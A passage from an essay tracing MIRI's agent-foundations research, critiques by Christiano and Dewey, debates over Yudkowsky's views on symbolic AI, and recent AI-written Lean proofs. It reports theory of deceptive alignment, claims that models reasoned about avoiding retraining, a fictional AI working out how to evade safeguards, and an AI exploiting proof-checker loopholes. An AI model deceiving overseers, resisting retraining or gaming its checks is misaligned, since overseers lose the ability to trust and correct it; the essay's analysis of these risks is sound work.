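The agenda overlapped with "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper led by Amodei and Chris Olah, both then at Google Brain. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2016), the main difference was that Amodei and Olah's group started with problems that researchers could study in existing systems, while the agent foundations work started with the problems people understood least. MIRI still believed that a formal theory might provide stronger guarantees than most people thought possible.

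By 2016, MIRI no longer talked about proving an AI friendly. When it answered questions from the public that October, a staff member said that researchers didn't generally think in those terms, and that the main difficulty was design rather than verification (MIRI, 2016). The staff member thought one could probably prove statistical facts about parts of a realistic system, such as that a component's error rate approaches zero under certain assumptions, but said it wasn't clear how useful this would be. Another staff member called the search for "proven" solutions unrealistic.

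### Christiano's case for using existing methods

Paul Christiano, who had worked with Yudkowsky on probabilistic self-trust, was at OpenAI by 2016 and argued for what he called "prosaic" AI alignment. He thought people might build general AI by scaling up existing methods, without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. If so, safety researchers did not have to guess what the AI would look like and could start work immediately. If they found that such systems were impossible to align, it would also help to know early, while there was time to coordinate on something else.

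Christiano proposed building a capable AI in stages. People would first train a fairly weak AI to act in ways they would approve of. Many copies of it, working together, would then judge the behavior of a stronger AI during its training. The stronger AI would help train the next one, and so on.

Like a tiling agent, this scheme depends on each generation producing a trustworthy successor, but it replaces proof with supervised training. It may also need far fewer generations. If ten rounds of training each carry a 1% risk of ruining the AI's goals, the goals stay intact about 90% of the time. Nobody had measured the actual risk per round, though, and it could have been much higher.

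Christiano also thought the target was larger than MIRI supposed. In his view, an AI needs only a vague understanding of people to know that they don't want it to kill or manipulate them. If it gets that much right, it will ask questions and accept corrections, which will improve its understanding. He compared the target to a massive crater of "good enough" behaviors around the right one, where anything that lands inside ends up near the center. If he is right, small errors shrink from one stage to the next instead of accumulating.

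Wei Dai doubted that the first stage would work, because a weak AI would have to recognize hard philosophical questions before it could refer them to people. In his example, an AI's trading partner proposes merging the two systems. The offer gets worse every second, and the AI warns its owner not to read the arguments because a superintelligence wrote them and they might manipulate him. Christiano replied that competition and bad philosophy were real problems but mostly separate from control, and that people could refine their judgments in advance, during training.

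In the October 2016 discussion, Soares identified a more basic disagreement with Christiano about how hard it would be to align an AI without a principled theory of how it did its abstract reasoning. Later events support Christiano on whether the approach would be relevant. In 2017 he and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI from people's comparisons of its behavior, and OpenAI used a later version of it to train ChatGPT. This doesn't show that the method can control an AI much more capable than its supervisors, which was the question he and Soares disagreed about.

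### Dewey's assessment

Open Philanthropy, which funded both kinds of research, tried to judge the value of MIRI's theoretical work. In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led its work on technical AI safety, published his own assessment of what MIRI called "highly reliable agent design". This research covered logical uncertainty, decision theory, tiling agents and related attempts to give a complete, principled description of good reasoning. Dewey and others had spent over 100 hours trying to write a detailed argument for it, but had not produced one that both persuaded them and captured MIRI's views.

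Dewey agreed with much of MIRI's reasoning. He thought some design mistakes would be catastrophic, that people might not be able to intervene after a certain point, and that existing theories such as AIXI were unsatisfying. But he thought the research had only about a 25% chance of applying to early advanced AI. He knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms had helped anyone predict or fix a problem in a real AI system. Even if MIRI found the right axioms, they might require too much computation, or use concepts too different from those that best described a neural network.

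He also gave weight to AI researchers' lack of enthusiasm. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review some of the papers, and most were not impressed with them as a way of reducing risk. Taking this into account, he put the chance that a mature theory would help significantly at about 20%, assuming researchers did little other safety work. He was about 75% confident that other research, especially teaching AI to reason from human examples and feedback, looked more promising. That lowered his final estimate to around 10%.

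These figures are rough judgments, and Dewey expected some of the assessment to be wrong. He also saw a weakness in his argument from lack of enthusiasm, because he believed MIRI had made a significant advance in philosophical decision theory that few philosophers had taken up. He still wanted the agent design work to continue at roughly its existing size, because almost nobody else would do it and a 10% chance that it would be very useful was worth paying for.

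Soares's reply shows how much MIRI's thinking had changed since 2008. He did not expect the code of a general AI to be free of bugs or "literally proven-safe". He thought a serious flaw would most likely either stop the system from working or make it misaligned in a way its developers could easily see. He worried more about small early decisions that would be hard to undo. His example was the way the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text, a choice from the early 1970s that was still causing security holes decades later.

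### Four arguments for the same research

Part of Dewey's difficulty was that MIRI's supporters did not all give the same reason for the work. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, separated four:

| Argument | What the research has to produce | Must developers build the AI from the theory? |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some knowledge that helps with safety | No |
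| Deconfusion | Clearer concepts, even without an exact theory | No |
| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build at least one safe AI | Yes |
| Prediction | A theory exact enough to predict roughly what any AI will do | No |

Precise specification requires a theory that lets people understand and predict how some advanced AI system will act, and its developers may choose a convenient system. Prediction requires such a theory for every AI system, including a neural network that nobody can interpret.

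None of the four arguments requires the final AI to be symbolic. Precise specification comes closest, because people would have to construct the AI from the theory, but the theory could use probabilities as well as logic. Demski, whose later work on tiling also relies on probabilities, expected that people would eventually be able to build agents from the ground up. Critics of this argument had already doubted both that an exact theory of good reasoning exists (Christiano and Rohin Shah, another safety researcher) and that people could use one if it did (Dewey).

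Deep learning made precise specification much less promising, because somebody would have to build the theoretical design before other developers reached general AI by training. Prediction became more relevant, but it is the most demanding of the four. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who defended it, although critics sometimes attributed it to MIRI's researchers. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, did pursue it, hoping for something like statistical mechanics, which predicts how a gas behaves without following every molecule.

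Deconfusion, the argument that MIRI's staff used most, still applies to neural networks, since people can be confused about those too. Its weakness is that nobody can say how much less confused developers must be to build a safe AI. Shah argued that clearer concepts without an exact theory would be too many steps away from a real system to help.

### New foundations, then public advocacy

MIRI had changed direction again in early 2017, before Dewey's assessment appeared, shifting much of its effort to finding a different way to build learning machines. Nate Soares (2018), in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, described the aim as an alternative to gradient descent, which trains neural networks by making small adjustments to their weights. The alternative would be as broadly applicable but transparent from the start, "without being GOFAI". The researchers wrote much of their code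 in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic. Soares admitted that their algorithms would not sort pictures of cats anytime soon.

He also wrote that he had stumbled on a solution to the original tiling problem and that a paper would be out soon, "or, at least, eventually." MIRI kept most of the new research private by default, so outsiders had little evidence to judge it by.

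In December 2020, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* reported that the project had "largely failed". Neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. Soares didn't know whether to blame its execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. They had also been moving too slowly, given how soon they thought general AI might arrive. Lack of money was probably not the main reason, since MIRI spent about $7.4 million that year, more than four times its 2016 budget. In 2015 Soares had set MIRI what he called a very ambitious benchmark for 2020, a version of AIXI that could reason about itself as part of the world, but MIRI did not announce one.

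The failure didn't make MIRI more optimistic about mainstream methods. MIRI later explained that it spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans and supporting its older research on a smaller scale. In 2023, it turned mainly to policy and public communication. MIRI (2024) described the new goal as an international agreement to halt progress toward AI smarter than humans until people understood it far better. MIRI continued some research, but *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) reports that it moved away from agent foundations because it no longer expected significant results in time.

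Soares and Yudkowsky's institute had once hoped to prove that a new kind of mind was safe, but by then the two had concluded that people at their present level of ability should not try to align a superintelligence. They thought humanity should first make people smarter, perhaps by uploading human minds to computers, and let those people solve the problem.

### Which premises survived

The case for proving an AI friendly depended on a system that people had designed and could read. Deep learning replaced such systems with trained networks. Nobody could write down a trained network's goal, so it could not appear in a theorem.

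Deep learning also removed from the research plan, at least for a time, the AI that improves by rewriting its source code. The code that runs a neural network is short, and almost everything the network can do comes from its weights, so an AI that read its own code would learn very little about itself. Until 2022, AI systems improved mainly because people trained larger networks on more data. The calculation about a million consecutive rewrites did not describe this process well. Training adjusts the weights a very large number of times, but the AI doesn't approve the adjustments, and developers can test the result and throw it away.

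The other premises did not depend on how people built the AI. Tests still cover only the cases somebody tries, and an AI that faithfully pursues a wrong goal is still pursuing the wrong goal. It also remained as uncertain as before whether people could recover from a serious mistake.

Researchers also adapted the worry about goals to neural networks. Soares pointed out in 2018 that evolution selected humans for reproducing, but humans developed goals of their own and now use birth control. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), a paper that MIRI supported, considers how training might produce a similar mismatch. The training process searches for a network that scores well, and that network may itself search for ways to achieve some objective. This inner objective can differ from the one the network is scored on, yet produce the same behavior during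 training.

In the most worrying case, which the paper calls deceptive alignment, the network understands the training objective but pursues it only as a means to its own goal. Yudkowsky and colleagues had warned in 2010 that an unsafe AI might imitate benevolence until it was powerful. The 2019 paper described how ordinary training could produce such an AI without anyone intending it or the AI rewriting its code. The argument was theoretical at the time, and nobody had yet observed deceptive alignment in a real system.

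## Did the Friendly AI researchers expect symbolic AI?

According to a common account, Yudkowsky and his colleagues expected a superintelligence built from logic, neural networks took them by surprise, and they then applied their old fears to the new machines. The account is partly right, but it runs together four different claims:

1. Classical symbolic AI would reach general intelligence.
2. Neural networks would not, or at least not soon.
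3. The designers of a safe AI must understand how it works.
4. Logic is a useful setting for studying one problem in isolation.

Someone could doubt neural networks, insist on understanding an AI before switching it on, and use logic as a simplified model, yet still be sure that no logic program would ever think. Yudkowsky held roughly this combination of views and published much of it before deep learning took off.

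### Against both schools, 1998 to 2008

In September 1998, Emmanuel Charpentier suggested on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of technological optimists, that programmers could copy the brain's neural network. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Classical AI vs. connectionism*, replied that classical AI and connectionism were both "flat wrong". He described classical AI as manipulating meaningful symbols by the high-level rules of abstract thought, and connectionism as the idea that nobody can program intelligence explicitly, so it has to be captured in a neural net. He believed programmers would have to write thought by hand, which would take a lot of hard work.

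Charpentier had asked how anyone could program analogy. Yudkowsky pointed to Copycat, Douglas Hofstadter's program for solving puzzles about strings of letters. In one puzzle, abc changes to abd, and the program has to work out what iijjkk should change to. A program that only replaced the last letter with the next one in the alphabet would answer iijjkl. Copycat can link neighboring letters, group them into pairs, and match the last pair to the c, which gives iijjll. Many small pieces of code compete to build these descriptions, and which of them run depends partly on chance. People programmed Copycat's abilities instead of training it on data like a neural network, but it doesn't deduce its answers from axioms.

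Yudkowsky's own design at the time had two levels. The upper level would handle conflicting and incomplete beliefs about as imperfectly as a person does. It could also direct fast, stupid algorithms, including classical AI programs for jobs like arithmetic and chess. He compared this to Charpentier using a pocket calculator. He expected the mind to use logic as a tool, not to be built out of it.

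He developed a more detailed theory in "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence", which he wrote in 2002 and published in 2007. It has five levels: code, sensory modalities such as vision, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. The concepts depend on the sensory level beneath them, unlike in Cyc, where people typed the concepts in. But he still expected people to design the levels.

By 2008, Yudkowsky was tired of strangers asking whether he built neural networks or expert systems, as if there were nothing else. In a blog post, "Logical or Connectionist AI?", he wrote that logic is good at checking that a manipulation of general laws preserves truth, as long as the laws are exactly true in the model. He thought researchers had misused logic for years by giving programs tokens with suggestive names, such as "Socrates" and "human", and treating the results as thought. He believed the systems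 usually called GOFAI would not produce general intelligence even on a computer the size of the moon.

He said this opinion came from his own view of intelligence, not from the long record of failed logic programs. Those programs also all ran on silicon, and nobody concludes from their failure that AI needs carbon transistors. He was attacking an argument he often heard for neural networks, that logical systems are rigid and have failed, whereas networks are flexible and so will succeed. This is persuasive only if there are just two approaches, because if there are thousands, the failure of one is hardly evidence for any other. He added that networks had also failed to produce real AI for 30 years, and from that he concluded only that people should stop calling them a revolutionary new idea.

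In the post, Yudkowsky thought backpropagation involved deeper mathematics than a syllogism about Socrates. He also called a network more analyzable than an expert system, because more of its cognitive work happens on a chip where somebody can look at it, while much of an expert system's happens in the head of whoever types in the facts. Two years earlier he had called neural networks opaque. The two remarks are compatible, since all of a network's weights can be inspected even if nobody can understand them, but a believer in symbolic AI would be unlikely to call networks more analyzable.

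### A recollection and its correction

The claim that Yudkowsky still favored symbolic AI in the mid-2010s came up in late 2025, after he and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book argues that any superintelligence built with anything like current methods will kill everyone. Clara Collier reviewed it that September in the magazine *Asterisk*. In her review, *More Was Possible*, she wrote that the AIs in Yudkowsky's posts from around 2008 were "hand-coded", each with its own architecture, and that he had doubted neural networks for years.

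A commenter named Yarrow, not Collier, called those AIs symbolic, in the discussion under the Effective Altruism Forum post *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*. Yarrow quoted the review and added that as late as 2015 or 2016 Yudkowsky had thought symbolic AI was more likely than deep learning to lead to general AI. Another reader said this claim looked made up and quoted the line about the moon.

Yarrow answered that Yudkowsky had said in a Facebook group that deep learning was not the royal road to general AI. Yarrow wasn't sure what kind of system Yudkowsky had preferred, and suggested that he might have distinguished symbolic AI from GOFAI or changed his mind after 2008. The other reader asked for the original comment.

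The commenter seems to have become more certain of this memory over time. An earlier post, apparently by the same person, dated the conversation to between 2014 and 2017. The writer remembered Yudkowsky's doubts about neural networks, but was less sure that he had leaned toward symbolic AI. The later comments state his preference for symbolic AI without qualification.

On January 18, 2026, Yarrow added a correction to these comments and several others. After finding the old Facebook exchanges with Yudkowsky and Rob Bensinger, from around 2016 to 2018, Yarrow reported misremembering "some important details" and asked readers to treat the recollections as unreliable. Yarrow also crossed out the claim about symbolic AI in two of the other comments.

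The correction removes the only direct evidence that Yudkowsky favored symbolic AI, though it doesn't prove that he rejected it in those exchanges. His writings from 1998 to 2008 suggest that he didn't favor it, and Soares ruled out GOFAI when he announced MIRI's new research in 2018. On this evidence, the first claim is false of Yudkowsky and of MIRI's later research program.

Some people around them did have more faith in symbolic AI. Hanson defended Cyc during the 2008 debate, in a post titled "I Heart Cyc". He found it reasonable to think, as Lenat did, that AIs learned slowly mainly because they knew so little, and that people should enter knowledge by hand until the systems could learn by reading and asking questions. Goertzel's OpenCog was a hybrid that combined a probabilistic logic engine with an evolutionary search for useful programs and a system for spreading attention among the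 items in its memory. But Hanson and Goertzel, two of the more prominent supporters of symbolic methods in these debates, were also critics of Yudkowsky's case. Hanson doubted that one AI would suddenly outgrow all the others, and Goertzel rejected the demand for a proof of friendliness.

### The mistake about neural networks

The second claim is much closer to the truth. "I'm no fan of neurons," Yudkowsky wrote in the comments on his 2008 post, and elsewhere he mocked the hopes for neural networks. He clearly didn't expect artificial networks to produce general AI soon, though he never said that they couldn't work, and he accepted that duplicating a brain would eventually succeed.

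Readers have since argued about how much to infer from these remarks. One proposed comparing how likely each remark would be from someone who expected networks to work and from someone who didn't. As a made-up example, suppose five mocking remarks are each twice as likely to come from a skeptic. If they are independent, together they favor skepticism by 2⁵, or 32 to 1. But a general dislike of hype could explain all five, and then they would be little stronger evidence than one. Another reader suggested that even if Yudkowsky had seen the potential of modern networks, he would probably have kept it out of his public writing because he would have worried about how hard they were to align.

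In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Yudkowsky counted his doubts about neural networks among his wrong predictions. He had not expected deep learning to get from early successes like AlphaGo all the way to general AI, and he said Gwern had judged this better. Collier gives him credit for admitting the mistake.

Many other people made it too. Gwern recalls that in 2008 even Schmidhuber's laboratory, which promoted its work energetically, had little more to show than a contest win with handwritten digits. Researchers also worried that backpropagation would get stuck at settings where every small change made the error worse, even though much better settings existed elsewhere. This problem turned out to be much less serious in networks with far more weights than they need to fit their data. One participant in these discussions realized this sometime between 2010 and 2014 and says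 it was the main reason he changed his mind.

Gwern thinks Legg was the only person who got the prospects and timing of deep learning right, though partly for the wrong reasons. Legg extrapolated the growth of computing power, which worked well. But he also expected discoveries about the brain to supply much of the design, and Gwern thinks they contributed very little to the best current systems.

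It is harder to say when Yudkowsky changed his mind. AlphaGo's victory in 2016 reportedly surprised him. In 2023 he told a TED audience that the companies scaling up AI might be "zero to two" breakthroughs away from something smarter than humanity, each as big as the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. Yarrow complained that Yudkowsky had never publicly explained the change, and nobody in the fundraiser discussion produced an explanation. Although the accompanying recollection was unreliable, the complaint is fair, because an explanation would help others judge Yudkowsky's current forecasts.

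### Why people took MIRI for a symbolic AI project

Yudkowsky certainly held the third claim, that the designers of a safe AI must understand it, although by 2013 he was willing to accept an opaque part if it only formed beliefs. People can easily mistake the third claim for a belief in symbolic AI, because systems built from readable rules are the most familiar kind that people can understand.

A programmer who had worked around machine learning since the 1990s wrote that MIRI's papers from the 2010s had a "Cyc smell". The programmer meant that they seemed to rest on the old assumption that the inner workings of intelligence can be made mostly legible. Another reader objected that Yudkowsky had criticized Cyc for years and that his own approach was Bayesian, based on probabilities and rules for updating them. The programmer accepted the correction but replied that Bayesian methods stay legible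 only on fairly simple problems.

A spam filter is an example of what the programmer had in mind. Suppose half of the clinic's email is spam. The word "prize" appears in 10% of spam and 0.5% of genuine messages, so it favors spam by 20 to 1. The word "appointment" appears in 1% of spam and 10% of genuine messages, so it favors a genuine message by 10 to 1. If an email contains both words and the filter treats them as independent, the odds are 2 to 1 that it is spam, a probability of about 67%. The filter is not symbolic AI in the classical sense, because it learned these numbers by counting words in old messages and nobody wrote a rule about prizes, but anyone can see what each number means.

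This works much less well for a photograph. A single pixel is almost no help in telling an apple from a can of Coke, so a program has to combine thousands of pixels, and most of the combinations have no names. The programmer thought that anyone who put a camera on a small robot would learn this within a year.

Yudkowsky wanted a system that was as capable as a brain but that its designers understood about as well as they would a spam filter. He had reasons for wanting one, but neither he nor anyone else had shown that such a design exists. This is a better criticism of MIRI than the charge that it expected symbolic AI.

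Some of the confusion comes from the term "good old-fashioned AI" (GOFAI). As another reader pointed out, people sometimes use it for deduction with symbols and sometimes for everything except deep learning. The broad meaning would cover spam filters, evolutionary search and programs that write other programs. Yudkowsky's hand-written 1998 design was GOFAI in the broad sense but not in the narrow one.

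MIRI's papers made the confusion worse because the best-known ones were full of formal logic. In a later blog comment, Yudkowsky wrote that "MIRI doesn't assume all AIs will be logical" and explained why it had used logic anyway. He suggested that people who are confused about something very big can list the deepest obstacles and assume away all but one. He considered the tiling problem suitable because several people could state it exactly and work on it together, and because any AI that could reason about itself ought to find it easy. He said the researchers knew when they used logic that it represents real life badly.

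The tiling paper's caveat about probabilities supports this explanation, so MIRI's researchers did believe the fourth claim, that logic was useful for isolating a problem. They were probably right, since the Löbian obstacle is far easier to see in logic than in a working AI. It is much less clear that isolating this problem helped anyone make a real AI safer, and Dewey doubted that it had in his 2017 assessment.

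MIRI's hiring also made outsiders suspicious. One critic argued that MIRI had in effect bet against neural networks by recruiting people trained in mathematics and philosophy and ignoring neuroscience and early deep learning. Another reader replied that MIRI had hired these people to work out what humans should want from an AI and what might prevent them from getting it, however the AI was built. The critic largely accepted this, but still thought MIRI had missed an opportunity to study neural networks and the origins of human kindness.

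The reply fits the research on tiling and decision theory well, but it fits the years after 2017 less well because MIRI was then trying to find a new way to build learning machines. An institute that expected neural networks to win would presumably have hired more people who knew how to train them. The hiring is reasonable evidence that MIRI underrated neural networks, but not that anyone there expected a machine like Cyc.

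### Whether the wrong forecast matters

Collier was troubled less by the bad forecast than by Yudkowsky reaching the same conclusion for different reasons. In 2006, on this reading, he assumed that people would craft AIs by hand, and he predicted that an AI's values would shift suddenly as it became superintelligent. In 2025, he and Soares argued that AIs would have alien values because companies grow them through training. This made Collier suspect that no evidence about real AI could change the conclusion.

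That description makes the old argument sound more dependent on hand-coding than it was. The smiley-face story was aimed at Hibbard's learning machine, whose goal stays fixed, and the same worry applies almost unchanged to a trained neural network.

Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee giving a personal view in the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, went further and wrote that symbolic AI versus deep learning "was never a crux". Sabien said that Yudkowsky had always been fairly agnostic about how people would build general AI, and that some of his guesses were wrong but he had warned that such guesses were unreliable. Sabien compared this to playing chess against the program Stockfish, whose moves are hard to predict but which will predictably win. MIRI had argued that alignment would be hard even if people understood every part of the machine, so Sabien thought that deep learning only made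 things worse.

Sabien allowed one exception, that the choice of architecture would matter if a particular design made reliable alignment possible. But this exception covers most of what MIRI had tried to do. From about 2003 until 2020, its hopes depended largely on finding a design that people could understand well enough to trust. The type of AI was therefore central to the proposed solution, though it may have been a side issue in the argument that superintelligence is dangerous.

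It may also affect how dangerous superintelligence is. Another reader of the fundraiser discussion objected that Sabien defended the mild claim that superintelligence would be hard to make safe, while the book claimed that it would almost certainly kill everyone. To support the stronger claim, MIRI would have to rule out milder outcomes, such as an AI that makes a deal with people, or one that has no goals and acts as a tool. The reader thought this would require details about how real AI works.

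Collier suggested one such detail. Today's most capable AIs learn from text people wrote, which contains human values and ways of thinking, and their failures so far have mostly been easy to understand. For example, chatbots flatter their users because flattery keeps people engaged. Sabien answered that the book's online supplement had dealt with this at length, and that current AIs were already showing the deception and hacking MIRI had predicted. Both appealed to the behavior of actual neural networks, which suggests that the details do matter.

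The argument continued on LessWrong, under a reply to the review. Clara Collier conceded that the review had been careless about the intelligence explosion, but maintained that the book's case needed a sharp break between the first dangerous AI and earlier systems. In the book's main story, an AI called Sable thinks for 16 hours overnight and works out how to get past its safeguards. A critic of the review responded that this wasn't a new kind of thinking, since models in 2024 had already reasoned about how to avoid retraining, and that Sable was only the first one clever enough to carry out a plan. Collier answered that if Sable differs from earlier models only in degree, then studying their failures should help people contain it. No such models existed to study in 2008, when Yudkowsky was dismissing both logic and neural networks.

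## Neural networks become the theorem provers

Yudkowsky saw neither logic nor neural networks as a likely route to general AI, but the two together have become very powerful in mathematics. A neural network writes a proof in a formal language, and a small symbolic program checks it. By December 2026, AI systems working this way had formalized some of the longest proofs in mathematics and proved conjectures that people had failed to prove for decades or longer.

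The network learns by trial and error. Given a formal statement, it proposes a step or a whole proof, which the checker accepts or rejects. The accepted proofs become training data, and the improved network then tries the statements it couldn't prove before.

Most of this work uses Lean. In Lean, the argument for refusing Bob's request at the clinic could look like this:

```
theorem refuse_bob (medical priv owner refuse : Prop)
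    (rule1 : medical → priv)
    (rule2 : priv → ¬owner → refuse)
    (fact1 : medical) (fact2 : ¬owner) : refuse := by
  apply rule2
  · exact rule1 fact1
  · exact fact2
```

Everything up to `:= by` is the statement, and the last three lines are the proof. The statement introduces four propositions about Bob's request (`priv` is short for "private"), then gives two rules, two facts and the conclusion to be proved, which is a refusal. The proof works backwards from the refusal. The second rule requires a refusal if the scan is private and Bob doesn't own it, so `apply rule2` replaces the goal with those two conditions. The next line proves the first condition from the rule about medical files, and the last line supplies the fact that Bob is not the owner.

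If a network began with `exact fact1` instead, Lean would reject the step, because the fact that the scan is medical is not a proof of refusal. Strict checking makes even rare successes useful. If a network proves a statement once in every thousand independent attempts, it has a 95% chance of finding a proof within 3,000 attempts. It can then learn from that proof without a person sorting it from the failures.

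### How AlphaProof learned

*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes one of the best-known systems of this kind, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof. AlphaProof treats proving as a game for one player. The position is the list of goals still to prove, and each line of Lean is a move. As in AlphaGo, neural networks guide the search by suggesting moves and evaluating positions. A position is good if the rest of the proof looks short. When a move splits a goal in two, as `apply rule2` does, the system must prove both parts, so it judges the position by the harder one.

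This helps with the combinatorial explosion that held back early theorem provers. If a proof takes 20 steps and each step has 100 plausible moves, there are 10⁴⁰ possible sequences. If the network narrows each choice to three moves, about 3.5 billion sequences remain, and the search can abandon most of them early. The Logic Theorist also used heuristics to narrow its search, but its creators wrote them by hand.

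AlphaProof needed far more formal problems than people had written. Hubert and colleagues used a language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements, many of them versions of the same problem. Mistranslations did little harm, because AlphaProof could still learn from trying to prove or disprove the altered statement. For a particularly hard problem, the system also generated many variants and practiced on them before returning to the original.

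Google DeepMind (2024) tested AlphaProof on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. People first translated the problems into Lean. AlphaProof solved three of the six, including the hardest, and a separate geometry system solved a fourth. Together, the four solutions earned a silver-medal score. But some solutions took up to three days, while the students had two sessions of four and a half hours.

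AlphaProof was a specialized system, but by 2026 general-purpose language models could do similar work by writing Lean files, reading the error messages and trying again. Dozens of these models could work on the same project.

### From contest problems to very long proofs

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof is 129 pages long and relies on a great deal of earlier mathematics. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had a five-year grant to formalize it. In August 2026, agents running Anthropic's language model Claude formalized it in 11 days.

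Anthropic reports that its early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The successful run used Prove2Me, a platform that Columbia University's DAPLab (2026) helped build. Prove2Me keeps a graph of which statements depend on which, so many agents could work in parallel and reuse one another's results. The agents proved about 29,500 intermediate theorems in 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Mathlib, the main library of Lean mathematics. The model wrote about six billion tokens (words or pieces of words), averaging roughly 6,300 per second.

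According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people commented on priorities and offered encouragement, but the only Lean they wrote was a one-line statement of the goal. Before agents worked on an intermediate statement, other agents usually checked whether it was true, and they caught several false ones early. The agents were poor at predicting their own speed. On the fifth morning, they still allowed one to three weeks in their shared plan for the rest of the proof of a theorem by Barry Mazur, and they finished it that evening.

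In The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Buzzard says that we learn a lot from the result about what formalization can now do, but nothing about mathematics. Mathematicians had already accepted Wiles's proof for three decades.

The classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, has a much longer proof. About 100 mathematicians contributed to the original, which fills roughly 15,000 pages. In the Zulip Chat Archive (2024), a Lean user thought it would be hopeless for people to formalize something so long, but suggested it as a standard challenge for AI. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced that its staff had met the challenge in 24 days by directing dozens of agents, which produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean.

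Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) lists typographical errors, missing assumptions and 34 more noteworthy departures from the published record. The most substantial concerned an argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues explain in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that they had to use a different one. The classification itself still held, as did most of the theorems in Gwern's anecdotes about flawed proofs.

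AI systems were also proving new theorems. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which includes the original 1859 hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, describes it as the product of months of expert-guided work with Claude. It was about 17 million lines of Lean and had no paper for people to read. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports compiling all 175,187 files and finding no errors in them with Lean's checker, or with a second, independent program run on everything the theorems depend on.

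Three days after Alpöge's release, Anthropic and then OpenAI published AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem that had been open since the late 1970s. The theorem concerns two calculations on a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a 20-by-20 table, both formulas have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ terms, but a shortcut computes the determinant in a few thousand operations. According to the theorem, the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because no fixed power of the table's size bounds the number of additions and multiplications it needs. Both proofs have Lean versions, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

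### An opaque prover and a small checker

People could accept these theorems without trusting the networks or understanding how they found the proofs, because Lean's checker, called the kernel, examines every step. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, describes even the part of Lean that translates a user's input into full formal detail as "untrusted by design". If that part produces nonsense, the kernel should reject it.

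This removes much of the old conflict between the two schools, at least for proofs. The opaque network invents the proofs, where flexibility and learned intuition help most, and the symbolic checker verifies them, the only step that requires exact rules. In 2006 Yudkowsky suggested that a true AI might take over the human role in verifying a chip, choosing the lemmas. In the Fermat project, AI both chose the lemmas and proved them, but it was a neural network of the kind he had distrusted.

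But the kernel can have bugs. *Lean4Lean* (2024) notes that nobody had reported a bug that let false proofs through the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version. But AI systems have become very good at finding such bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number, and repeatedly halve it when it is even or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Lean accepted the disproof even though it was invalid.

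De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traces the mistake to a missing check on certain complicated definitions. His team had a fix ready an hour after the report. An independent checker called nanoda also accepted the false proof, but because of a different bug, which its developers had already fixed in a newer version.

In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson, a longtime developer of proof assistants, drew a skeptical lesson from this. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past the original kernel. He prefers Milner's older design, which doesn't need to store complete proofs for a second checker. De Moura soon had some evidence for independent checkers, when a specialized OpenAI system found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel and nanoda caught all of them.

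Still, the Collatz file got past both checkers. Having two offers less protection against an AI deliberately looking for a loophole than against accidents, because the AI doesn't submit proofs at random.

A better safeguard is to prove the checker correct. Claude wrote such a checker, con-leche, under the close supervision of Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) calls it the first Lean kernel that is both written in Lean and proved consistent. Lean's official kernel checked the consistency proof. Con-leche was ready in time for people to use it on Alpöge's proof.

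An AI designed con-leche to replace the program that checks its proofs, and the old checker verified the new one's consistency proof. Tiling agents were supposed to do this without help. Löb's theorem still applies, so the proof has to assume that a certain set theory is consistent, much as Fallenstein and Kumar had to assume a large cardinal. A compiler bug could also make con-leche unreliable, so Breitner used AI to translate it into another programming language, Rust, and to prove that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. The result is much better than an unverified checker, but people still chose the consistency assumption and decided to trust the new checker.

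### What the checker leaves to people

A valid proof can still prove the wrong statement. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard gives a Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

This statement is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A sound checker would reject any proof of it, so this mistake would soon be noticed. A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If we require *a*, *b* and *c* to be positive but also require *c* to be smaller than *a*, the statement becomes true and takes one line to prove, but it is no longer Fermat's theorem.

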